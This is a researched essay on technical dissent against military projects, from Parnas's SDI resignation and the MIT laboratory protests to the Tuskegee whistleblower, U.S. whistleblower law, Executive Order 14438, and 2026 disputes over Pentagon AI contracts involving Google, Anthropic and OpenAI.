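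His argument began with a difference between software and most other engineering. If a bridge holds ten tonnes and twenty tonnes, engineers can be fairly sure that it will hold fifteen. They can't make the same inference about software, because one wrong instruction can make it fail on an input almost identical to one it handled correctly. Testing every possibility is also impractical. A program with only 40 independent yes-or-no choices has about a trillion possible paths, and trying them all at a thousand tests a second would take 35 years.

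People still rely on large programs because users run them under real conditions, find the errors and get programmers to correct them. Parnas argued that this could not happen with SDI:

- Its designers could not know in advance how Soviet warheads, decoys and countermeasures would behave.
- Nobody could stage a realistic nuclear attack to test the whole system.
- The battle would be over too quickly for programmers to find and fix a fault.

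Simulations would help only if the designers had guessed correctly what the enemy would do. A mathematical proof that the program met its specification would have the same weakness, because the specification would contain the same guesses. Parnas argued that the United States could never be confident enough in the system to give up its own missiles, while the Soviet Union, fearing that it might work, would build more. He did not claim that the system was certain to fail.

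The rest of the panel, which became known as the Eastport Study Group, reported that December. Its members agreed that the early designs were unsound, because the contractors had chosen the weapons and sensors first and left the software until later. But they thought a decentralised system could solve the problem. If each battle station could fight mostly on its own, engineers could test stations separately and a fault in one need not disable the others. Parnas replied that the stations would still have to share information about targets, and that an unexpected Soviet tactic could defeat all of them at once, since they would all rely on the same wrong assumptions.

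The disagreement depended partly on what the shield was for. A system that might fail badly could still complicate Soviet military planning, a reasonable aim, but it could not fulfill Reagan's promise to make nuclear missiles obsolete. Parnas had the better argument about that goal, because dividing the system up did not provide the realistic test he had asked for.

Parnas's resignation did not stop the panel or SDI, but it drew the attention of Congress, the press and other computer scientists to the software problem, which they argued about in public for years. He could publish his essays because they relied on general facts about software rather than secrets. Roy Woodruff could not have done the same with the X-ray laser results. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that there was a significant chance of catastrophic failure the first time such a system was used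 in war. Parnas deserves only part of the credit, because other experts had raised similar doubts.

Parnas later wrote that none of the scientists he asked for comments disputed his technical conclusions, but some told him that SDI should continue because the money would advance computer science. If that view was common, a panel of computer scientists would have had a reason to discuss how to build the system and avoid asking whether it could be built.

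### MIT and its special laboratories

Parnas could leave a panel by himself, but in 1969 students and professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked whether a whole university should stop doing weapons research. MIT ran two large "special laboratories", which together made up about half of its budget. Lincoln Laboratory worked mainly on military electronics. The Instrumentation Laboratory, founded by the engineer Charles Stark Draper, had designed the guidance system for the Apollo Moon missions and was also working on guidance for the Navy's Poseidon nuclear missile.

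On 4 March some researchers and students stopped work for a day and held public discussions about the uses of science. Faculty supporters had issued a statement opposing missile defence and calling for research to turn from weapons towards social and environmental problems. The Union of Concerned Scientists grew out of this protest.

In April MIT's president, Howard Johnson, appointed a 22-member panel to review the laboratories. William Pounds, dean of the management school, chaired it, and the members included laboratory staff, students and critics such as the linguist Noam Chomsky. That October the panel recommended that MIT keep both laboratories, move them towards civilian work, reduce secrecy and set up a standing committee to review new projects.

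Civilian sponsors did not offer enough money to replace the military's. Protests continued, and in November police cleared demonstrators from outside the Instrumentation Laboratory. In May 1970 Johnson announced that MIT would separate from the laboratory, which by then bore Draper's name. It became an independent non-profit company in July 1973, while Lincoln Laboratory stayed with MIT.

The Draper Laboratory stayed in the same city and later designed guidance for the Navy's Trident missiles. Separation satisfied people who thought a university should not develop nuclear weapons systems, but not those who wanted fewer of the weapons. Chomsky had opposed it, arguing that the work would continue where fewer people could see or challenge it. The laboratory kept its sponsor, but the university's students and professors could no longer demand a review of what its engineers did.

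### The boards compared

The Gray Board belongs in the comparison because it, too, could only recommend.

| Board | Who appointed it | Who framed the question | Who could publish | Who had to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Advisory Committee, 1949 | The president | The AEC, though members widened it | The government, which kept the report secret until 1974 | Nobody |
| Gray Board, 1954 | The AEC | The AEC's general manager, in the charges | The AEC, which released the hearing transcript | The AEC's commissioners, who had to decide the case |
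| MIT review panel, 1969 | MIT's president | MIT's president, under pressure from protesters | MIT, which made the report public | Nobody formally, though the faculty expected a reply |
| SDI computing panel, 1985 | The SDI office | The SDI office | The SDI office, though Parnas published his own objections | Nobody |

Advisers appointed by the sponsor could still oppose its plans, as Truman's appointees did with the hydrogen bomb. A duty to answer did not guarantee a fair hearing, because the AEC's commissioners upheld the Gray Board's result while disowning part of its reasoning. Publication seems to have had the most effect on what happened afterwards. Parnas's opponents had to reply to him in public within months, but outsiders could not read the case against the hydrogen bomb until the weapon had been in the arsenal for about twenty years.

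## Whistleblowing and the law that protects it

David Parnas could resign from a missile defence panel and publish his reasons because he had a job elsewhere and his argument contained no secrets. Most insiders have to report problems to people who can punish them. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the US Public Health Service, objected to the Tuskegee syphilis study internally for years before he gave his documents to a reporter. Her news agency published a story that ended the study. Congress had not yet passed a whistleblower law for federal employees. The laws it has passed since would protect someone like Buxtun, but they help people whose evidence is secret much less.

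### The Tuskegee syphilis study

In 1932 the Public Health Service began following nearly 400 Black men with syphilis in Macon County, Alabama, near the town of Tuskegee, along with about 200 healthy men for comparison. According to The American Scholar, the doctors told the infected men only that they had "bad blood," gave them tonics and aspirin, and performed painful spinal taps to find out whether the disease had reached the nervous system. They also offered free meals, and burial expenses in return for permission to do an autopsy. Syphilis can cause blindness, heart damage, insanity and death, and by 1943 doctors could easily cure it with penicillin. The researchers withheld the drug because they wanted to see what the disease did untreated.

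The researchers published their results in medical journals, so secrecy does not explain why the study lasted forty years. In 1965 Irwin Schatz, a young heart specialist in Detroit, read one of the articles and wrote to its lead author that he was astounded doctors would leave patients with a potentially fatal disease untreated when an effective treatment existed. A co-author filed the letter with a note that it was the first of its kind and that she did not plan to answer it. Schatz had no position in the Public Health Service, and nobody there had a duty to answer his letter or pass it on.

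Buxtun joined the Public Health Service in 1965 to trace people with venereal disease in San Francisco. He overheard a colleague talking about a doctor in Alabama who had given penicillin to a man with advanced syphilis. Officials were angry with the doctor, who had not known that the man was a research subject. Buxtun telephoned the Communicable Disease Center in Atlanta and asked for everything it had on the Tuskegee syphilis study, and it sent him about ten reports. After reading them and learning about the Nuremberg doctors' trial, he wrote a report comparing the study to the Nazi experiments. His supervisor did not stop him from sending it, but asked him not to mention the supervisor's name when someone came to fire Buxtun, because the supervisor had a family and wanted to keep his own job.

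In November 1966 Buxtun wrote to William Brown, who headed the Service's venereal disease section, and asked whether anyone had told the men what the study was. Brown drafted a reply saying they were volunteers who could leave at any time, but he apparently never sent it. Brown was responsible for the study, so he was handling a complaint against his own section, and no rule required him to pass the complaint on to anyone else.

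The following March, Brown had Buxtun come to Atlanta to meet several officials. One of them was John Cutler, an assistant surgeon general who was deeply involved in the study and had earlier run the syphilis experiments in Guatemala. By Buxtun's account, Cutler scolded him and insisted that the men were volunteers. Buxtun then read aloud from one of Cutler's reports, which stated that the men would not have taken part without the "suasion" of burial expenses. Cutler replied that a colleague must have written that. Buxtun evidently had the better evidence, but the officials judging his complaint were the people he was complaining about. He heard nothing more from Brown.

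Buxtun wrote again in November 1968, seven months after the assassination of Martin Luther King Jr. This time he warned that a study whose subjects were all Black was "political dynamite". Brown did not answer, but in 1969 he convened a panel of experts from outside the Public Health Service, unlike the Atlanta meeting, which was made up of the study's own staff. But Brown chose the panel's members, who were medical men, and none of them represented the subjects. Only one member, Gene Stollerman, argued for treating the subjects, and the panel let the study continue.

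A few others had objected too, including Bill Jenkins, one of the first African Americans to work for the centre in Atlanta. Buxtun was unusual mainly in his persistence. He left the Service for law school in 1968 and kept telling journalists he knew about the study. One of them asked him to drop the subject. In 1972 he tried Edith Lederer, who had been an Associated Press reporter for six months, and this time he took her to his flat and showed her the documents. Her bureau chief gave the story to a more experienced colleague, Jean Heller, and the agency published it on 25 July 1972. The government appointed another panel, which recommended ending the study, and officials did so that November. Senate hearings and a class-action lawsuit followed.

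The doctors on Brown's panel already knew the medical facts that the newspapers reported, but the newspapers reached people who had no stake in the research and who could vote, sue or hold hearings. Buxtun could lawfully give the reports to Lederer because the study had never been classified. If it had been, giving them to her could have been a crime.

### How often whistleblowers suffer

Buxtun expected to lose his job but did not. To find out what usually happens to whistleblowers, Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, randomly sampled 30 cases from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from the Government Accountability Project, a campaign group, and the other from Wikipedia. They used interviews and press reports to answer 58 questions about each case, typically spending 90 minutes to three hours on it. The cases date from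 1978 to 2020. Of these, 43 percent concerned government bodies, and the most common field was intelligence.

Beri and Baker found that 17 of the whistleblowers (57 percent) suffered retaliation. They could not find out whether three others did, so the share may be as high as 67 percent. Four received death threats. Reporting damaged the career prospects of between 43 and 57 percent.

At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied seem to have acted partly for moral reasons. Money played a part in 27 percent of the cases, although rewards were rarely on offer. Whistleblowers have a reason to describe their motives as noble, so Beri and Baker compared the whistleblowers' statements with other people's accounts and with the incentives of colleagues who had kept quiet. These comparisons should help, but a researcher reading newspaper interviews still cannot be sure why somebody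 acted.

Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone inside the organisation, and half to someone outside it. By their last report, more than 80 percent had gone outside. Buxtun, who went to Brown and later to the Associated Press, fits this pattern. Other research has also found the pattern, which suggests that many people who go to the press or to a legislator have already tried the internal channels.

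The sample has serious weaknesses, as Beri and Baker acknowledge. They included only people whose reports succeeded and whose cases were famous enough to appear on a list. The net effect on the retaliation figure is unclear. Dismissals make better news stories, which would raise it, but the sample would miss employees whose managers forced them out before anyone acted on their reports, which would lower it. The American Scholar cites a higher figure from a study of 216 corporate frauds, which also included only cases that came to light. In that study, more than 82 percent of the named employees who reported the fraud were fired, pressed to resign or punished in some other way.

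The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, has surveyed employees about wrongdoing several times since 1980. In its surveys of the early 1980s, roughly 70 percent of those who had seen wrongdoing had not reported it, and the most common reason they gave was that they thought nothing would be done. In 2010, about a third of those who believed they had been identified as the source of a report said someone had threatened or punished them for it.

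The board's figure of a third is probably closer than 57 percent to what an ordinary civil servant should expect. But it covers small matters as well as large ones, and a scientist who accuses a major weapons programme of fraud may have more in common with the people on Beri and Baker's lists. The figure also depends on what employees perceived. Some may have blamed a deserved bad review on their complaint, while others may never have learned why they missed a promotion.

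### Which law covers whom

American insiders have different rights depending on who employs them, even if they work in the same building on the same project.

| Insider | Main law against retaliation | Who investigates | Who can order a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil servant at most agencies | 5 U.S.C. 2302 | Office of Special Counsel | Merit Systems Protection Board, with appeal to the courts |
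| Member of the armed forces | 10 U.S.C. 1034 | An inspector general | The service, through a board that corrects military records |
| Employee of a defence contractor or grantee | 10 U.S.C. 4701 | The Defense Department's inspector general | The agency's head, then a federal court |
| Intelligence employee or contractor | 50 U.S.C. 3234 | An inspector general | The agency's head |

A civil servant who suffers retaliation can complain to the Special Counsel, who can take the case to the Merit Systems Protection Board. If the Special Counsel has not acted within 120 days, she can go to the board herself. She has to show that her report contributed to the agency's action against her. The agency must then meet a demanding standard, proving by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. But the system depends on officials whom the president appoints.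 In early 2025 President Trump dismissed the Special Counsel and a member of the board, and for several months the board had too few members to decide appeals.

The law for service members forbids anyone to restrict a soldier's lawful communication with Congress or an inspector general. It also protects soldiers who report wrongdoing up the chain of command. A soldier normally has a year to complain of retaliation. An inspector general investigates, and the service can then correct the soldier's record, for example by removing a bad evaluation. The statute does not let the soldier sue. A soldier also cannot simply resign, so retaliation by a commander is harder to escape than that by a civilian manager.

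Two nearly identical statutes protect contractors' staff, one for the Defense Department and NASA and the other, 41 U.S.C. 4712, for most civilian agencies. According to the National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026), both also cover employees of organisations that receive grants. University staff can therefore be protected when they report a broken rule connected with a federal grant, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The American Scholar states that no federal statute protects people who expose abusive studies at their own institutions. This is too sweeping for federally funded studies, but may be true of a study paid for by a drug company.

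Neither contractor statute applies to the intelligence agencies. A separate law protects their employees and contractors when they report wrongdoing to supervisors, inspectors general or the congressional intelligence committees. It does not let them go to court if the agency rules against them.

### A contractor's scientist with a classified concern

Suppose a physicist works for a company developing a secret microwave weapon for the Air Force. She measures more radiation near the test stand than the contract's safety rules allow, and her manager leaves the readings out of the company's report to the Air Force.

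Section 4701 protects a contractor's employee who discloses information that she reasonably believes is evidence of a violation of a rule related to the contract, or of a substantial and specific danger to health or safety. Like the law for civil servants, it does not cover an objection to the weapon itself.

She may report to several kinds of people without losing this protection:

- a manager or compliance officer at her company whose job includes dealing with misconduct
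- the Air Force officials who supervise the contract
- the Defense Department's inspector general or the Government Accountability Office
- a member of Congress or the staff of a congressional committee

The statute protects her from retaliation, but it gives her no new right to disclose classified information. She may share the secret details only with someone authorised to hear them, and only through a secure channel. The inspector general has classified channels for this, separate from the public website. If the weapon belongs to a special access programme, where officials keep a list of everyone allowed to know about it, she first has to find out which investigators are on the list. She may not go to a newspaper. She can tell a private lawyer without a clearance when she complained and when her company demoted her, but not what she measured.

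If the company does demote her, she has three years to complain to the inspector general, who investigates and reports to the head of the agency. Each side has to prove the same things as in a civil servant's case. Timing can help her case, for instance if her manager knew about her disclosure and demoted her a week later. The head of the agency can order the company to reinstate her with back pay. If the agency refuses or takes too long, she can sue in a federal district court and ask for a jury. But in a case about a secret weapon, the government may claim that the evidence is a state secret, and a judge who accepts the claim can exclude it or dismiss the case.

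A whistleblower who works for a contractor is in a much weaker position if the Defense Department withdraws her security clearance. Normally the department gives its reasons and lets her answer them at a hearing. Under the U.S. Code (2014), the head of an agency can end someone's access to classified information without the usual procedures if following them would endanger national security, but must then report this to the congressional intelligence committees.

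Federal law forbids officials to withdraw a security clearance in retaliation for a lawful report, and Congress extended this ban to contractors' employees in 2018. An employee who suspects retaliation can complain to an inspector general and then ask a panel of inspectors general to review the case, but the panel can only recommend a remedy. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not review the merits of a clearance decision, and judges have generally been reluctant to review the merits too.

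The company also now has an honest reason to dismiss her, since a physicist without a clearance cannot enter the laboratory. Under the contractor statutes, an employer may not retaliate just because a government official asks it to, but it may obey a mandatory order that the official has the legal authority to give. An order to remove someone who has lost her clearance would probably qualify.

She keeps her right to report what she already knows to the inspector general and Congress, and she can still pursue a claim over the demotion. But she cannot consult her readings, and she must keep the secret while it is classified. Aldric Saucier, a missile defence scientist who lost his job and clearance after complaining of waste, was in a similar position.

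### Congress as an outside channel

Congress is the only body on the physicist's list that can both hear secrets and act independently of the president. The Government Accountability Office works for Congress, and everyone else belongs to her company or to the executive branch. A committee can demand documents, question officials under oath and cut a programme's budget. Members of Congress have access through their office and do not need security clearances, but their staff do. The defence and intelligence committees have cleared staff and secure rooms.

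An individual member of Congress has much less power than a committee. The Justice Department's *Requests by Individual Members of Congress for Executive Branch Information* (2019) explains that the executive branch negotiates over information only with committees, subcommittees and their chairs. Agencies may give "sympathetic consideration" to other members' requests but do not have to. If the physicist takes her concern to a member of the minority party, the law protects her, but the member may be unable to get the test records that would confirm it. She would do better with a committee's staff if the chair is interested, but he may not be, especially if the weapon is built in his state or his party controls the White House.

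Intelligence staff must follow a more elaborate procedure. Under a 1998 law, an employee or contractor with an "urgent concern" takes it to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee may still contact the committees, but must first tell the agency's head and follow instructions for doing so securely.

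This procedure stalled in 2019, when an intelligence employee complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence did not send it to Congress within seven days, because the Justice Department advised him that it did not meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. The complaint still reached Congress because the inspector general was willing to tell the committees that it was being withheld. They received it only in late September, after a public dispute, and the House impeached Trump over it. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April.

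### Executive Order 14438

On 20 November 2026, less than three weeks after Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, Trump signed Executive Order 14438, the White House's *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (2026). The order applies to companies with federal contracts, which number about 100,000 according to ABC News' *Trump orders federal contractors to coordinate with White House on congressional inquiries* (2026), and to their subcontractors.

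The law firm Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026) describes an order requiring a contractor to immediately tell the White House and its contracting agency about any congressional request concerning its "communications or work with the executive branch", including requests it had already received. The contractor must follow instructions to withhold communications that the White House or the agency has decided are covered by executive privilege, the president's power to keep some deliberations confidential. Agencies must coordinate with the White House and contractors on "appropriate responses", and must consider cancelling the contracts of companies that do not comply or barring them from future ones.

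The White House argues that agencies will stop sharing sensitive information with contractors who might pass it to Congress without asking first. This argument has some merit. Courts have held that only the president can claim executive privilege, and he cannot claim it for a document if he does not know a company is about to hand it over. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Between A Rock And A Hard Place* (2026), consulting agencies before answering Congress was already consistent with contractors' earlier practice.

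But the duty to notify covers far more than privileged documents. In August the Justice Department had concluded that executive privilege can cover the president's communications with private advisers. The National Law Review's *New Executive Order Puts Government Contractors Between the White House and Congress* (2026) lists the department's three conditions: the communications must be confidential, relate to official presidential decisions, and involve or reflect exchanges with the president or his direct advisers. A physicist's radiation readings would almost never meet these conditions, though the government might have other grounds for withholding them. Under the order, her company would still have to report a committee's request for them.

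#### What changes for companies

If the White House tells a company to withhold a document and a congressional committee subpoenas it, the company could lose its contracts for handing the document over or be prosecuted for contempt of Congress for refusing. The order does not protect it from prosecution. In FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*, Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, points out that the whistleblower statutes do not stop the government from cancelling a company's contract for answering Congress.

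The order does not require a company to get White House permission to appear before a committee, according to the law firm Moore & Van Allen's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Notify the White House* (2026). The firm also reads the order as excluding inquiries into a company's unrelated commercial business. *Executive Order 14438 Creates New Notice And Coordination Requirements For Congressional Requests* (2026), from the law firm Taft, Stettinius & Hollister, finds that the order applies to procurement contracts but does not expressly cover grants. A professor with an Air Force grant may therefore not be covered, while the contractor that runs a national laboratory probably is.

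#### What changes for individuals

The order contains no provisions on employees, and a president cannot repeal a statute by executive order. The physicist can still tell a congressional committee what she measured, and section 4701 still forbids her employer to punish her for it. The National Law Review adds that no contract or company policy can waive this right, and that an employer generally cannot make her give notice or ask for approval first.

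She may still find the right harder to use. A cautious company might tell its staff to send every contact with Congress to the legal department, and an employee could easily think that instruction applies to her own complaint. It is also unclear whether a "congressional request" includes a call from committee staff to one employee. No court has decided whether an instruction under the order could count as the kind of mandatory government directive that excuses an employer for retaliating.

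The order could also affect what happens after she reports. If the committee takes her seriously, it will probably ask the company for its correspondence with the Air Force about the test stand. The company must then alert the White House and the Air Force, so the sponsor learns of the inquiry early and may guess who prompted it. Officials could also tell the company to withhold some of the letters that would support her account. She would still have her legal protection, but the committee might have no evidence besides her account.

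#### Whether the order is lawful

Tillipman called the order "clearly unconstitutional". The National Law Review's *A Highwire Act* (2026) summarises the grounds on which lawyers expect it to be challenged. The order relies partly on a procurement statute that may not give the president this much power over contractors. It may also interfere with Congress's power to issue subpoenas and with contractors' freedom of speech.

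No lawsuit had been reported by early December 2026. On 3 December Representative Jamie Raskin and Senator Richard Blumenthal, both about to lead investigating committees, wrote to Trump asking him to rescind the order. They compared it to a "mob-boss" tactic and cited a law against racketeering. The Los Angeles Times' *Democrats ask Trump to rescind executive order on federal contractors* (2026) notes that their letter has little legal effect because that law generally does not apply to the government itself.

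A company might also have had little to challenge yet. Moore & Van Allen note that the order is not self-executing, meaning that agencies have to impose the duties on contractors, probably through new contract clauses. The White House budget office had no deadline for telling agencies how to do this. The new Congress was not due to meet until 3 January 2027, so none of its new committee chairs had yet sent a contractor a subpoena that the White House could tell the contractor to resist.

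## Staff dissent at AI developers with military contracts

Most engineers at the large AI companies build products for the general public. They hold no security clearance and could find work at a rival firm, so they should risk less by objecting to a military contract than a weapons scientist would. Thousands of them have objected since 2018, often under their own names, but the companies have usually kept the contracts.

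### Project Maven

In 2018 Google was working for the Pentagon on Project Maven, which then used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). Google honoured the contract but chose not to renew it. It also published AI principles listing applications it would not pursue, including weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

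The principles led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract the same year, according to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). Alex Turner worked on AI safety at DeepMind, Google's AI research division, until June 2026.

The Maven petition is AI staff's clearest success, but it did not end Maven. Palantir, a defence software company, now sells the system, and the American military has used it to select targets in the war with Iran, as The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* notes. MIT's missile-guidance work also continued after the university gave up the laboratory that did it.

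In May 2024 nearly 200 Google DeepMind workers, about 5 percent of the division, signed a letter urging the company to end its contracts with military organisations and create a new governance body. Google took no decisive action, according to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*. On 4 February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its principles, less than seven years after adopting them. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote the announcement, which cited a global competition for leadership in AI.

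The revised principles call for human oversight and respect for international law, and Hassabis later told staff that nothing had changed. Turner disagreed. He argued that Google had replaced commitments never to do certain things with a judgement about whether a project's benefits substantially outweighed its harms, and that a company can persuade itself that it has passed such a test. The change also weakened the position of staff who wanted to object. From 2025 they could no longer point to the 2018 rule against weapons, and could only argue that their managers had misjudged the benefits and harms.

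### Anthropic's refusal

The next major dispute began with executives at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic let military users analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations with Claude, but its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks without a human deciding that it should.

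In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for AI tools. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept an any-lawful-use clause, which lets the government use a system for every purpose the law allows. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI could draw far more from data about Americans than legislators had anticipated when they wrote surveillance law.

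The Pentagon held that a supplier may not restrict lawful use. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the any-lawful-use clause into every AI services contract. He met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other suppliers, who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

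Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could no longer do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* records that government lawyers later retreated from the ban on contractors, telling a court that they could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department.

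### The two lawsuits

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. According to Anthropic's brief (2026), a California court blocked one designation on 26 March, and the government appealed. On 27 August the judge in that case, Rita Lin, struck down the designation. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond before punishing it.

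Lin was unconvinced that officials feared sabotage. The government's only explanation was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. Immediately after announcing the ban, the department kept negotiating with Anthropic and told the company that "we are very close here". Lin also found that once the military had installed Claude, Anthropic could not access it or see how it was used. She accepted that the department was free to buy its AI from someone else.

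The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the judges declined to suspend the second designation while they considered the case. They were reluctant to manage how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). On 25 September they ruled two to one for the Pentagon. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work the department thought the contract allowed. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law concerned a supplier's actions, whatever its motive.

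Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the government could not use this law to blacklist a supplier for being "honest and upfront" about the limits it enforces, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her objection is serious because a customer can plan more easily around a company that says in advance what its product may not do than around one that hides a weakness. Under the majority's reading, that disclosure can count against the company.

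Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the department may keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but the rest of the government may still buy it.

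The Pentagon has not softened its position on Anthropic. On 20 November Emil Michael, its under secretary for research, said on CNBC that the company's products were "definitely supply chain risks". He said a supplier is of little use to weapons developers if they can't use its products to develop weapons, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. But on 19 November it raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares on Nasdaq, Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reported. A weapons laboratory that gets nearly all its money from one department could not have survived refusing it.

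### How a company's refusal affects staff

An Anthropic engineer who opposed autonomous weapons did not have to confront a manager about them, because the company had made the same objection and was facing consequences for it. But the company's refusal covered only two uses. The military kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, so an engineer who opposed that war would still have been at odds with Anthropic.

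The refusal also gave staff at other companies something specific to ask for. More than 900 Google employees publicly called on their company to support Anthropic's two limits. Researchers at Google and OpenAI signed a legal brief backing Anthropic's lawsuits. Turner writes that eighteen of the signers were from DeepMind and that he had recruited eight of them. One of his recruits was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini models.

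The brief seems to have had some effect on the Pentagon. In a March 2026 article that Turner reproduces, the New York Times reported that some officials were already reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven after a protest eight years earlier. The signatures added to their worry that Google might back out again. Google and the Pentagon still signed a deal the following month.

Anthropic's punishment also gave executives at other companies a reason to comply. Turner warned Google's lawyers that if the threat against Anthropic stood, the government could use it in every later negotiation with Google, and he urged them to file their own brief. Microsoft filed one, but Google did not.

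### OpenAI's contract

On 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said that he shared Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified systems. Gold's *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal* quotes an anonymous employee, who said that many colleagues "really respect" Anthropic for standing up to the Pentagon.

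Other employees commented publicly under their own names. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, posted on X that he did not think the deal "was worth it". He later added that he was proud to work somewhere people could speak their minds. Jasmine Wang, who works on AI safety, wanted independent lawyers to analyse the contract. She reposted analyses that supported the company's account and others that called the terms "weasel language".

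On 2 March, three days after the deal, Altman announced amended terms that set clearer limits on the use of OpenAI's services for surveillance. The added language he posted did not mention autonomous weapons. The next day he told a staff meeting that rushing the deal had been a "mistake". He also said that OpenAI could not weigh in on particular military operations.

The contract went ahead, but staff dissent helped get it amended. How much it helped is unclear, because outside critics had also attacked the published terms over the same weekend. Altman admitted publicly that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and he was repairing the company's reputation as well as answering its employees.

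### The campaign inside Google

Turner began organising at Google in January 2026, after federal immigration officers shot two people dead in Minneapolis. At first he wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to the agencies involved, but he turned his attention to the Pentagon because of the pressure on Anthropic. His account is partisan and openly angry, and several of the people he criticises have not given their side. But it describes in unusual detail how an insider tried to change a contract before the company signed it.

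Turner doubted that mass protest would work, because he thought Google could replace a hundred research engineers but not a handful of stars. He also thought management could easily break up a group of senior people by offering some of them retention bonuses. He therefore concentrated on Dean, who in 2018 had signed a pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. In late February about 250 employees signed a petition asking Dean to oppose a deal. Turner hoped Dean would tell Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that he would leave if the company signed one.

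Turner also took holiday to write a 25-page counterproposal. It would have ruled out autonomous targeting without human control and untargeted profiling of people, while allowing uses such as missile defence. A review body would have advised on contracts, and a yearly report to all AI staff would have listed any cases where executives overrode its advice. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. According to Turner, one sent him to their subordinates, who said an answer would take months, and neither gave him an assessment. Meanwhile, senior managers assured him that Google would not sign.

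He also sought help outside the company. On 25 February, the audience at a Paris conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI voted almost unanimously, by show of hands, for a statement supporting Anthropic's right to do business. The association's leaders promised to poll its members formally but, Turner writes, never did. Several of the prominent scientists he approached had signed a call in 2025 for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Opposing a particular government in the week of its ultimatum could have carried more risk than signing a general principle.

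### The letter of April 2026

On 27 April more than 600 Google employees, many of them from DeepMind, published a letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon. More than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed openly. The signatories argued that on a classified network Google could not know what the military was doing with its models, so refusing classified work was the only sure way to avoid helping with serious harm. Turner signed, although he thought a ban on every classified contract went too far.

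Google signed a classified contract the same day. The contract allows "any lawful government purpose", and lawyers told The Information that its language on surveillance and autonomous weapons does not bind the government. Google called the contract an extension of an agreement from the previous November. Turner learned of the new contract from a group chat at 11:45 p.m., and he writes that Google never announced it internally. On 1 May the Defense Department named eight companies, including Google, that had agreed to supply AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

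Turner infers from the lack of binding limits that Dean never threatened to leave. That does not follow. Turner also concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected such limits from Google, so Dean could have made the threat without securing them.

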